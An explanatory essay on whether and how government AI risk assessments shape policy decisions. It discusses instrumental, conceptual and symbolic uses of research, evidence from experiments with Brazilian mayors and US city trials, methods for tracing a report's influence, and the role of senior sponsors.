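# What makes government AI risk assessments change policy decisions

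## What a government AI risk assessment is and what it means to use one

A government AI risk assessment is a study, review or test that a government body requests, funds or runs to examine the dangers of artificial intelligence. These include AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that escape human control. The assessment is normally meant to inform a decision, such as whether to regulate a technology, restrict a product or spend money on defences.

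Officials often fund risk assessments and then make decisions without using them. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two powerful models from the AI company Anthropic. The government's own testing centre had apparently examined the technology only days earlier. Yet according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, and the centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. The British case is less clear. The UK set up the world's first state institute for testing advanced AI in 2023, and the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models. The government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). That alone does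 not prove that ministers ignored the institute, since its tests may have pointed to other measures.

The problem is much older than AI. Carol Weiss, a scholar who spent years studying how the US government uses social research, wrote in 1979 that most studies "appear to come and go without leaving any discernible mark" on policy. In her paper, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises, she thought researchers were disappointed partly because they looked for only one kind of effect.

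### Four forms of assessment

For a commissioned expert report, a government asks specialists to review the evidence and give a judgement. It usually sets terms of reference, meaning the written question and the limits of the inquiry. President Donald Trump has asked the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for such a report on AI risks, according to a White House statement reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

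A model test measures what a particular AI system can do. Testers might ask it to find flaws in software or plan a laboratory procedure, then score the results. The UK's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have after a company's safeguarded model shows a dangerous ability before anyone can run a similar model without the safeguards.

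In an international synthesis, scientists from many countries review published research, without doing new testing, and set out what they agree on and where they differ. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. It describes evidence and leaves policy choices to governments.

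Finally, a national risk register is a government's list of serious harms the country could face, with estimates of how likely and how bad each would be. The UK's National Risk Register, published by the Cabinet Office, lets planners compare a flood with a pandemic or a power failure. Its 2023 edition listed AI among the country's chronic (long-running) risks. A register entry says far less about AI than an expert report does, but it reaches emergency planners who would not read the report.

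An assessment's form probably affects the kind of influence it can have. A test of one model can directly inform a decision about that model. Because a synthesis isn't tied to a particular decision, people who judge it by whether it changed one will tend to consider it a failure.

### The British and American institutes

Two state bodies do much of the model testing. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after their release. Its mission, according to its website, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). It has no direct regulatory powers.

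Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although its staff have lately also reported informally to the White House. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Transformer pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

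The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026, so much of the writing about it uses "CAISI". As CAISI, it signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

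Neither body can compel anyone to act, so their findings matter only if someone else acts on them. Sometimes a company does. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. A company that fixes such a flaw has used the test, and the public may be safer as a result, but no government has changed a policy.

### Three kinds of use

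Researchers who study how officials handle evidence mostly distinguish three kinds of use. Instrumental use means a finding directly changes a specific decision. Conceptual use means an assessment changes how officials understand a problem without settling any particular decision. Symbolic use means an assessment serves to justify an existing position, delay action or claim authority.

Most people have instrumental use in mind when they ask whether a report "had an impact". Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticised the model behind this view, in which a lone decision-maker starts with a question, searches for information, weighs it and applies it. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) gives a real example, the US government's use of a formula to turn census counts into seats in Congress, but treats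 such cases as exceptions. Weiss had already written in 1977 that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", a line quoted by Carrie Conaway, a former research chief at Massachusetts's education department.

In a 1979 paper, Weiss described seven things people mean when they talk about using research. Each fits roughly into one of the three categories.

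| Weiss's model | How research and policy meet | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | A basic discovery leads to applied research, then to development, then to application | Instrumental |
| Problem-solving | Officials agree on a goal, lack some information, and find or commission a study that supplies it | Instrumental |
| Interactive | Researchers, journalists, planners, politicians and interest groups work out a problem together | Mostly conceptual |
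| Political | The sides have already formed, and each takes from the research what helps its case | Symbolic |
| Tactical | An agency points to the research, whatever its content, to deflect criticism or gain prestige | Symbolic |
| Enlightenment | Ideas from many studies spread slowly and change how people think about an issue | Conceptual |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy influence each other, and both follow the fashions of their time | Conceptual |

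In both the knowledge-driven and problem-solving models, a finding leads to a decision, but the first starts with a discovery and the second with a problem. Weiss thought the knowledge-driven model was rare in social science because findings there are seldom compelling enough to force a decision, do not easily become technologies, and are unlikely to get lawmakers' attention until the problem is already a political issue. AI test results may be more compelling, because a model either breaks into a practice network or does not. But lawmakers are just as unlikely to pay attention to them before the problem is a political issue.

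Interactive use is hard to classify. Discussion among many parties mostly changes how they see a problem, but it can also lead to a specific clause in a law. The research has then had an instrumental use, though nobody could trace it to one study.

Grouping the political and tactical models together as "symbolic" also hides a difference between them. A politician who cites a finding in a debate needs the finding, while an agency that commissions a study to look busy hardly needs one. Later writers have kept the two apart. The National Research Council lists citing evidence for or against a proposal as "tactical" use, and reserves "symbolic" for collecting information with no real intention of taking it seriously. It also lists "imposed" use, where a rule requires officials to apply research, and suggests this may be a variant of instrumental use.

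These labels don't rank the uses from better to worse. Symbolic use can do some good, because once a minister argues from evidence, opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence. Weiss also noted that research is more likely to affect the outcome when it has committed partisans behind it. Conceptual use can do harm, because ideas lose their caveats as they spread loosely through government, and wrong ideas spread as readily as right ones. Weiss called this "endarkenment".

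The categories are also hard to apply. The National Research Council warned that the boundaries between them are unclear, that researchers cannot observe officials' thinking, and that officials themselves probably cannot say exactly how they used what they read.

### One report, used three ways

To see the differences, suppose a government commissions researchers to report on AI and cyberattacks. They test several AI models on copies of the ageing software that hospitals run. The best model turns a newly announced flaw into a working attack in nine hours, and the researchers expect a freely downloadable model to match it within six months.

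The health ministry is drafting a rule that would give hospitals thirty days to install security fixes. An official reads the nine-hour figure, cuts the limit to three days for the most serious flaws, and finds money for the extra technicians. This is instrumental use. The test for it is the counterfactual, meaning what the ministry would have decided without the report, which in this case is a thirty-day limit for all flaws.

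The report has no visible effect at the finance ministry. Officials there had always assumed that only a few skilled groups could mount a serious attack on a bank. After reading the report, they begin to see such attacks as getting cheaper every year. Eighteen months later, they write a new resilience exercise for banks and build it around many attackers striking at once. Nobody on the team mentions the report, and some have forgotten it. This is conceptual use, and an evaluator who counted citations would miss it.

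For two years, the interior minister has wanted a new cyber agency. The minister holds up the report in parliament and introduces a bill that was ready before work on the report began. A colleague who opposes binding rules for AI companies used the report before it was finished, telling parliament that it would be premature to legislate until the experts were done. Both uses are symbolic, one to promote legislation and the other to delay it.

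The answer to whether a report was used depends on the person and the purpose. The same person may even use a report in two ways. If the interior minister first cites it for show, then reads the chapter on hospitals and rewrites one clause of the bill in response, the rewrite is an instrumental use.

Real cases are rarely labelled this clearly. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs about a letter from AISI that had arrived the day before. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quoted the institute's warning that companies now use AI to build their next models, with evidence that this speeds up development. The institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).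 Burnham's office released the letter that afternoon with a statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

Burnham presented the day as the start of a new conversation about AI, which sounds like conceptual use. But he had already said that AI would be central to Britain's plans for the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked the question, added that a parliamentary report had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier, though the report came from his own committee, so he had an interest in saying so. This suggests a second reading, in which the letter lent authority to a course that Burnham had largely chosen. A day is very little time for a letter to change a prime minister's mind, though Burnham may have heard the same warnings from the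 institute before. The two readings are compatible, and the published record does not show how much weight each deserves.

### Use is not the same as good policy

Whether a government uses an assessment does not show whether its decision was right. Suppose the invented report had also recommended a ban on releasing any model with hacking skills above a set level. A minister might accept every measurement in the report and still reject the ban, because hospital security teams use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and criminals could turn to foreign models that the ban would not reach. The minister might be right. A finding about the size of a danger does not determine how much danger a country should accept, or what it should give up to reduce it. Critics of the idea that policy follows from evidence have long objected that it leaves out such value judgements.

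The opposite mistake is just as possible, because a badly designed but frightening test could change a law within weeks and would count as a clear case of instrumental use.

A fairer standard is whether the people who made the decision had the finding, understood it, and could explain why they decided otherwise. By this standard, the main worry about the American export controls is that the testers' results seem to have had so little influence on the argument. Whether the testers got the outcome they wanted matters less, and it is not clear that they wanted a particular one. Unless somebody records the reasons for a decision, a report that officials considered and rejected looks the same as one that nobody read, because the policy stays unchanged in both cases.

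### From commission to follow-up

An assessment can fail at any of five steps: commission, conduct, delivery, use and follow-up. Weiss's explanation of why commissioned research so seldom settles a decision fits this sequence well. She listed eight circumstances that would all have to coincide for research to do so.

Half of these conditions concern how the assessment is commissioned. There must be a well-defined decision, people responsible for making it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and a clear idea of which information is missing. Much of this depends on the senior sponsor, meaning the minister, agency head, governor or committee chair who asks for the assessment and will receive it. The researchers then have to produce clear, well-supported findings in terms that match the choices on offer. Testers of AI models also often need the cooperation of the company whose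 product they are examining, a difficulty Weiss did not face.

Delivery means getting findings that officials can understand to them while they are still working on the issue. When officials use the findings, these must not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called the whole set of conditions an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". Even if each of the eight held four times out of five, independently of the others, all eight would hold together only about one time in six. In practice they are not independent, because a determined sponsor can secure several at once.

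Weiss's list ends at the decision, but the risk continues after it. In the invented case, the three-day limit protects no patients until hospitals install the fixes. Follow-up therefore needs both a risk owner, meaning the department or official formally responsible for acting on a given risk, and someone with the standing to ask a year later how many hospitals have complied.

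## How often commissioned research is used, and how researchers can tell

There is no reliable overall figure for how often governments use the research they pay for. In one of the few careful counts, 30 US cities went on to use 27% of the letters and emails they had tested in their own trials. In surveys, officials say that research plays a significant part in their work, but "use" in a survey can mean anything from rewriting a rule to remembering an idea. How much use evaluators find depends heavily on where they look and for how long.

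Davies and Nutley (2008), in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, describe how an evaluator can either follow a study forward to see who used it or work back from a decision to what influenced it. The first approach requires guessing in advance where the study's effects might appear, while the second requires separating the influence of one report from that of everything else the official had read and heard.

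One example is an evaluation of research funded by the Arthritis Research Campaign, a large charity. The evaluators chose 16 case studies and looked for five kinds of benefit, from journal papers to gains for the wider economy. Panels of experts then scored the results over repeated rounds. The scoring made very different projects comparable, though the scores were still the experts' opinions.

### Asking the people involved

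The simplest method is to ask officials what research they use, as Nathan Caplan and colleagues did with US federal officials in a study published in 1975. Studies in those years found little use. *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) recounts that Caplan and others later came to share Weiss's view that this was partly because researchers had counted only instrumental use.

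Later surveys covered all three kinds of use. *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (Amara, Ouimet and Landry, 2004) reports a survey of 833 Canadian government officials, in which instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use all played a significant role at the same time. The amount of use differed greatly between policy areas. A few factors predicted each kind of use, but their effects differed from one kind to another. A reform that makes officials more likely to act on research therefore won't necessarily change how they think about a problem.

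Surveys can understate or overstate how often officials use research. In the invented hospital case, the finance officials who came to see cyberattacks differently would honestly say they had never used the report. Davies and Nutley point out that organisations also build research into guidelines, forms and routines, so their staff can use it without knowing. On the other hand, few officials like to admit ignoring a study their own department paid for.

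Some researchers have tried to measure use more precisely by dividing it into steps. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, adapted Knott and Wildavsky's earlier six-step scale, in which each step supposedly builds on the one before. They mailed a questionnaire to Canadian social scientists in 1998 and analysed 1,129 responses. The last column below applies the scale to the hospital case.

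| Step | What the scholar reported | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | I sent my results to the practitioners concerned | The testers send their report to the health ministry |
| Cognition | They read and understood my reports | An official can explain where the nine-hour figure comes from |
| Reference | They cited my work in their own reports and strategies | The ministry cites the report in a consultation paper |
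| Effort | They tried to adopt my results | Staff draft a three-day limit for serious flaws |
| Influence | My results influenced their decision | The minister chooses three days over thirty |
| Application | My results led to applications and extensions | Hospitals meet the limit, and other services copy it |

Landry and colleagues found that the main barrier to research use was at the first stage, getting researchers to send out their findings at all. A commissioned assessment passes this stage almost automatically because someone asked for it. If it fails, it probably fails at a later stage, or reaches the office that ordered it but not the department that would have to act.

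Their survey is weak for this purpose because the respondents were scholars describing their own work. Scholars know whether they sent a report to a ministry, but can only guess whether anyone there understood it. The order of the steps is also doubtful, since a minister can cite a report in parliament without having read it, and so reach "reference" without "cognition". Davies and Nutley object that such scales assume a straight line from reading to acting, and overemphasize instrumental use.

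### Counting accepted recommendations

Governments often reply to a commissioned report by accepting or rejecting each of its recommendations. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of the report's influence, although it is easy to collect and compare.

Suppose the hospital researchers had made ten recommendations and the government accepted eight, an acceptance rate of 80%. An evaluator then reads the ministry's older planning papers and finds five of the eight already there, because the researchers had interviewed the officials who were writing those plans. Two more are to "continue to monitor" something. That leaves only the three-day limit, so the report changed one thing. Recommending what a department already plans can be useful, since it may protect the plan when money is short. But researchers who expect to be judged on their acceptance rate have a strong incentive to do it. A government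 may also accept a recommendation and never carry it out.

The same count also misses much of a report's influence. It excludes the bank exercise that the finance ministry designed eighteen months later, and a recommendation that ministers rejected after an argument that changed several minds. The International AI Safety Report leaves policy choices to governments, so it would score zero whatever its effect.

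Slow responses also make use harder to measure. Daviter quotes Carol Weiss's estimate that decision-makers may need "5 or 10 years or more" to respond to an accumulation of consistent evidence. An evaluator who checks after two years will miss most of that response, but after ten years will struggle to separate one report's contribution from that of all the others. A few researchers have tried to track use by tracing citations into policy documents and professional guidance as well as journals, but Davies and Nutley judge that this work has revealed comparatively little about effects outside universities.

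### An experiment on Brazilian mayors

None of these methods can establish what governments would have done without the research, but an experiment can. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran one at a 2016 convention in Brasília for newly elected and re-elected mayors (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session on research about letters reminding residents to pay their taxes on time. An instructor showed an example letter and explained how much such letters had raised payments in earlier trials. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

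Only 38% of the invited mayors came. Comparing them with the mayors who stayed away would be misleading, because the mayors who came were younger and better educated and might have sent letters anyway. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and adjusted for attendance:

effect of attending = (difference in adoption between the two groups) ÷ (difference in attendance between the two groups)

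Attending the session raised the share of municipalities using reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 31.7% in the uninvited group. Fewer than four in ten invited mayors attended, which implies a gap of only about four points between all invited and all uninvited municipalities. The 10.3-point estimate assumes that an invitation has no effect on a mayor who skips the session, which isn't quite true here because the organisers later emailed absent mayors a link to a summary, though few clicked on it.

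The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 21 points. Answers from the municipal tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, produced almost the same figure, which gives the estimate some support.

A follow-up survey without a comparison group could have badly overstated the session's effect. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the uninvited group, about 42% of their municipalities were sending reminders by the end. An evaluator might have credited the session for all of them, when about three-quarters would have been sending reminders anyway. This is the same error as counting recommendations that were already in the plan.

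Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the mayors may have responded to the reminder of a useful policy rather than to the evidence for it, and that a plain recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. The session also came from researchers at well-known universities and a municipal association that the mayors trusted.

### What cities did with their own trials

Commissioned research differs from the Brazilian session because the government has asked for it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied a case much closer to commissioned research. Between 2015 and 2019, departments in 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they communicate with the public. In one trial, a city compared its usual letter about unpaid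 traffic fines with a simpler one.

Conditions for using the results were very good. The changes were cheap, and the departments had helped design them. City lawyers and communications staff had dealt with any objections before the trial began. Each city got a short, non-technical report and a presentation. From 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had since used any of the versions it had tested. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases.

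The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether departments adopted an innovation. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), a policy brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues on the same trials, reports that departments adopted 10 of the 33 innovations that had a clear positive effect (30%) and 4 of the 16 that had no effect or made things worse (25%). The 118 researchers and practitioners who predicted the results had expected departments to adopt 47% of the clearly effective ones.

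These groups are small. A rough calculation from the counts gives a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so effective letters may have had a sizeable advantage that the study could not detect. Departments adopted 38% of the innovations in the top third by effect and 17% of those in the bottom third, which is weak evidence of such an advantage, though the difference could also be chance.

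Whether the city had been sending something similar before the trial was a far better predictor of adoption. When a trial changed an existing letter or email, the department kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%). When the trial introduced a new communication, the department used it again in only 6 of 52 (12%). The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 points.

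The researchers attribute this mainly to inertia. A department that already sends a monthly bill has staff and a routine for it, and only needs to change the wording. A new letter is sent again only if somebody decides to send it. Departments that failed to adopt a new letter had usually stopped sending letters altogether, rather than choosing a different version. Cost was probably not the main reason, because the pattern was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

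Several city staff still remembered the results years later, and 14 of 15 recalled them correctly. These people had reached "cognition" on the six-step ladder and gone no further. When the researchers asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful changes, they ranked having their leaders make it a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

The share of findings that changed a decision is probably lower than 27%. If departments adopt useless letters nearly as often as useful ones, many of the 20 adoptions owe little to the test result. The department may have kept the redesigned letter simply because the trial had supplied it. Similarly, a ministry might keep using a testing tool or reporting form that came with an AI risk assessment while ignoring the assessment's findings.

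### How officials change their minds

Conceptual use is harder to observe, but researchers can ask officials what they believe, show them a result and ask again. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, did this with 400 people, mostly through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies and development banks. Each participant estimated how much a programme, such as free school meals, would raise school enrolment, and assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects. The researchers then showed them invented study results, randomly chosen to be better or worse than they had expected.

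The method gives a number, *k*, for how far someone moves towards the new result:

new belief = old belief + *k* × (study result − old belief)

An official who expected a gain of 2 points, reads a study that found 4 and now expects 3 has a *k* of 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for combining old beliefs with new evidence, the right *k* depends on how uncertain each of the two is:

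*k* = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

If both have a standard deviation of 1 point, *k* should be 0.5. If the study is twice as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2, *k* falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the official should move only to 2.4.

Vivalt and Coville found that people changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad news and paid too little attention to how uncertain a study was. Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did, and were more confident, although they knew the studies less well. In a simulation based on these biases, someone who reads six studies expects an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for a perfect reasoner, and is overconfident in that estimate. The researchers who took part showed no clear sign of being less biased than the policymakers.

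The evidence for these biases is weaker than it may sound. The result on uncertainty was often not statistically significant, and participants did react to uncertainty when they divided real funds between programmes and further research. They allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers when the evidence for them had wide error margins.

Hjort and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials and found no preference for good news. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn a study's result. They gave more weight to larger studies, though not as much more as the difference in size justified. But 28% appeared not to change their estimates at all, possibly in part because rounding in the survey hid small changes.

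A change of belief in such an experiment is also very different from conceptual use in a ministry, because the participants answered minutes after reading the result, with no colleague or lobbyist telling them it was wrong.

### From reminder letters to AI risks

None of these experiments concerned AI, and the policies involved were much easier to adopt. A mayor can order a clearer reminder letter without facing lobbyists or asking a national parliament, and can see within months whether more people pay. A limit on releasing AI models could cost powerful companies a great deal of money, and experts disagree about whether it is necessary. If it prevents a disaster, nobody may ever be sure that it did. Hjort and colleagues warn that better information may change policy less readily when the policy is expensive, difficult or politically sensitive.

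Cities dropped most of the cheap changes that they had tested themselves, which is some reason to think a government won't do better than 27% with a report that calls for a new regulator. But AI assessments sometimes get more attention from leaders than the city letters did. City employees wanted their leaders to give the work more priority, and few mayors care much about the wording of a letter about parking fines. Andy Burnham quoted the AISI letter to MPs the day after it arrived. An assessment that gets that sort of attention may have better odds of changing policy than a nudge trial, though these studies don't measure those odds.

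The finding about existing routines probably applies better to AI, since inertia is not limited to city letters. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the research session seemed to have more effect in municipalities that were already sending reminders, though they note that a different model could also explain the pattern. A reasonable but untested guess is that an AI test result is more likely to affect policy if it changes a number in a rule that a ministry is already drafting, as in the hospital case, than if acting on it requires a new institution.

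The problem with uncertainty also matters for AI tests because their results vary so much in precision. Suppose one model completes a cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 300 of 1,000. Both have a success rate of 30%, but the data are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65% for the first model and about 27% to 33% for the second. An official who sees only "30%" in both summaries can't tell that the second estimate is much more precise. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to precision when they saw the number of observations instead of the equivalent error margins, so it would help if testers printed the number of attempts next to the rate.

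It is much less clear what a bias towards good news would mean for AI risk assessments. In the experiments, good news meant that a programme worked better than expected. An official reading a danger test might likewise give too much weight to a reassuring result, or might find an alarming one harder to forget. The existing experiments don't show which would happen, and their results conflict on whether officials have the bias even when judging ordinary social programmes.

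### Tracing a single decision

Few governments make major decisions about advanced AI, and researchers can't randomly assign which leaders receive a risk assessment. An evaluator therefore usually has one decision to study and no comparison group. In such cases, evaluators usually use process tracing, in which they reconstruct the steps that led to the decision and look for evidence that would be unlikely to exist if the assessment had made no difference.

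An evaluator can start by checking what the government was planning before the report. In the hospital case, a dated draft with a thirty-day limit for every flaw would show that the ministry had not already settled on three days. The interior minister's bill fails this check because it was ready before the research started. Publication dates can mislead, because testers often brief officials privately and drafts circulate for weeks. A report may still have strongly influenced a policy announced a week before it came out, so the evaluator needs to know when officials first heard the findings.

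The evaluator also has to establish that the decision-maker knew what the report had found, even without having read it. Briefing notes, diaries and minutes of meetings can help. Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers often lack the time to read research and may rely on briefings from more junior staff, so the evaluator should read the briefing as well as the report. If an adviser reduced the nine-hour finding to "AI is making attacks faster", the minister was not told the specific finding.

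The strongest evidence that a report influenced a decision is that the decision adopts something distinctive from the report. If the health ministry had only promised to strengthen cybersecurity, many other sources could explain the promise. A three-day limit for fixing the most serious flaws, with a note in the file about how quickly AI can turn a flaw into an attack, is much harder to explain without the report. The evaluator should still look for a common cause. A serious attack on a hospital could lead one official to commission a study and another to tighten the rules, and the study and the rules would then match even if neither had influenced the other.

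These checks also help with real cases. Burnham quoted AISI's letter, so he knew what it contained. But a committee of MPs had already published many of the same principles, so little in his call for humans to keep control of AI could only have come from the letter. On this evidence, the letter more likely affected the timing and force of his statement than the position he took.

The United States imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable so soon after the government's tests that an evaluator who had only the dates would probably have concluded that the tests led to the controls. Transformer's account of the struggle around the president suggests that they did not.

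Documents can be biased too. Officials write minutes knowing that others may read them, so they may credit a respectable report for a decision that was prompted by a donor's phone call. Researchers are especially likely to miss an assessment's influence when it stops a policy. If a ministry quietly drops a bad plan after reading an assessment, the public record shows no change, and researchers can only learn what happened from the abandoned draft.

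Influence also comes in degrees. A report may bring a decision forward by a year, or turn an even chance of action into a likely one, and an evaluator can rarely tell which. A ministry could make this much easier to judge by writing down what it expects to decide, and why, before the assessment arrives. Some officials would slant their predictions, particularly if they wanted the report to look important. But a dated prediction would still be better evidence than their account, two years later, of what they would have done.

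## How a senior sponsor affects whether an assessment is used

Governments seem to use assessments more often when somebody in power wanted them, but researchers don't know how much of the difference is due to the sponsor. In studies going back to the 1970s, officials named a particular person's interest as one of the main reasons a report had an effect. But ministers tend to ask for reports on problems they already plan to tackle, and those reports would look influential even if sponsorship had no effect.

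### What a sponsor supplies

A senior sponsor can tie an assessment's question to a decision. In the invented hospital case, a researcher working alone might ask how dangerous AI is to hospitals in general, while a health minister with a draft rule to finish would ask how quickly an attacker can exploit a newly announced flaw, because the answer shows whether thirty days is too long.

Michael Quinn Patton's *Intended Uses of Findings* (2008) describes a large evaluation of federal education policy that Congress ordered in the late 1970s. Paul Hill, who led it, had worked on the congressional staff. Years of debate had sharpened the questions. Positions on some points had hardened, so Hill looked for findings on those the parties could still negotiate. The evaluators consulted people in Congress from the planning stage onwards and supplied wording for amendments. Many specific changes to education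 law followed.

Sponsors can also get researchers access to data and people. An outside researcher can't make a hospital hand over its security logs, or make an AI company provide access to an unreleased model. A minister often can't either, but a minister's request is more awkward to refuse. This help probably matters more for AI than for most subjects, because private companies hold much of the evidence.

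The sponsor should also be a guaranteed reader. Patton (2000), in *Utilization-Focused Evaluation*, argues that "people, not organizations, use evaluation information", so naming a department as the recipient is not enough. He adds that decision-makers who showed little interest in a study at the start are unlikely to become interested at the end. When California's governor commissioned an AI report in 2024, the researchers knew from the start who wanted it.

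Finally, a sponsor helps protect officials from blame when they act on the result. Suppose a civil servant spends millions on technicians because of the nine-hour finding, and no attack comes. People will then see only the cost. If the minister asked for the study, the civil servant can say that the spending followed from the minister's request. Few officials would put this reasoning in writing, so this effect is harder to document than the others.

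A sponsor below the rank of minister can still be useful. A middle manager can ask a good question and read the answer carefully, but can seldom arrange access to other departments or protect the staff there.

### The personal factor

In 1975 Patton and some colleagues and students studied 20 evaluations of US federal health programmes. They interviewed the evaluators and the officials the evaluations were done for, and asked about 11 factors that might have affected whether the work was used, including the quality of the methods, the timing, politics, and whether the findings were surprising. They then asked each person to pick the one factor that had mattered most.

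Only politics and what the researchers called the personal factor came up consistently. The personal factor, which surprised the researchers, was an identifiable person or group who personally cared about the evaluation and its findings. Officials used the evaluation when such a person or group existed, and it had little effect when nobody cared. Other factors that mattered, such as timing, were nearly always tied to politics or the personal factor.

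In 1980, Lee Cronbach and colleagues at Stanford also thought that nothing affected the use of findings more than the personal factor. But they included the evaluator's desire to get attention for the findings as well as officials' interest in learning from them, so a persistent researcher supplies part of that factor.

The health study also gives some idea of how much a committed reader can achieve. In the study, 78% of decision-makers and 90% of evaluators said the evaluation had affected the programme. Yet none of the 20 evaluations led directly and immediately to a major decision about a programme. Most reduced officials' uncertainty or sped up a change already under way.

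In the most dramatic case, an administrator who liked a pilot programme ordered an evaluation and hoped for good results. The results were bad, and the programme ended. An official told the researchers that the evaluation carried "about a third of the weight" in the decision to end it.

This evidence comes from only twenty cases and relies on what people remembered and chose to say. Patton's definition of the personal factor is also partly circular, because it describes people taking direct responsibility for getting findings to the right readers, which is already a step towards use. The study also doesn't show that the person has to be senior. A programme manager who cares would count, but not a minister who orders a report and forgets about it.

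Shea (1991), a larger Canadian study whose results Patton recounts, found a similar pattern. It followed up 332 programme evaluations; instrumental use was reported for 55% and conceptual use for 65%. Evaluators reported significantly more instrumental use when they had identified specific decision-makers to take responsibility for using the findings, and when they had spent more hours with programme staff. Evaluations with more instrumental use tended to have less conceptual use, possibly because a study designed for a single decision is less useful to people who are not making it.

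### The sponsor or the plan?

The main objection to crediting sponsors with this influence is that they choose their subjects. A minister who has already decided to regulate something has good reason to commission a report on it. If regulation follows the report, an evaluator who looks only at the order of events will conclude that sponsored reports change policy. One official in Patton's study described a similar pattern, in which people close to the programme knew what was wrong and "were already taking actions before the findings".

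An invented example shows how large the illusion could be. Suppose ministers intend to act on 70% of the subjects they sponsor and 10% of those that others choose. When they intend to act, policy changes 90% of the time, and when they don't, it changes 5% of the time. The reports themselves make no difference at all. Policy then changes after this share of reports:

with a sponsor: (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.05) = 64.5%

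without a sponsor: (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 13.5%

Sponsored reports look nearly five times as influential, although nobody would have decided anything differently if every one of them had gone in the bin. To find the real effect of sponsorship, an evaluator would need four numbers instead of two:

effect of sponsorship = (rate of change with a report − rate without one, where there is a sponsor) − (the same difference, where there is no sponsor)

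In the example, both differences are zero. Shea's result has the same problem, because it is easier to find someone to take responsibility for the findings when someone already wants to act.

To separate the two, researchers could compare sponsored and unsponsored reports on subjects where the government's plans were similar, using the same kind of dated drafts that help in tracing a single decision. But documents never fully show how determined a minister was.

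Decisions that follow unwelcome findings are better evidence that an assessment had an effect. The administrator who hoped the pilot programme would succeed had no plan to end it, so the evaluation very likely contributed to the decision to do so. If sponsors regularly acted on results they disliked, it would be hard to argue that they only commissioned assessments that told them what they already wanted to hear. Even then, some other official might have acted on the same bad result without a sponsor.

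Researchers could also look at assessments whose sponsor left before they were finished. Ministers change jobs for reasons unrelated to the reports they have ordered. If departments mostly ignore these reports but use similar ones whose sponsors stayed, the sponsor probably matters. The comparison works best when the new minister belongs to the same party and keeps the same policies, because otherwise a change in policy could explain why a report was ignored.

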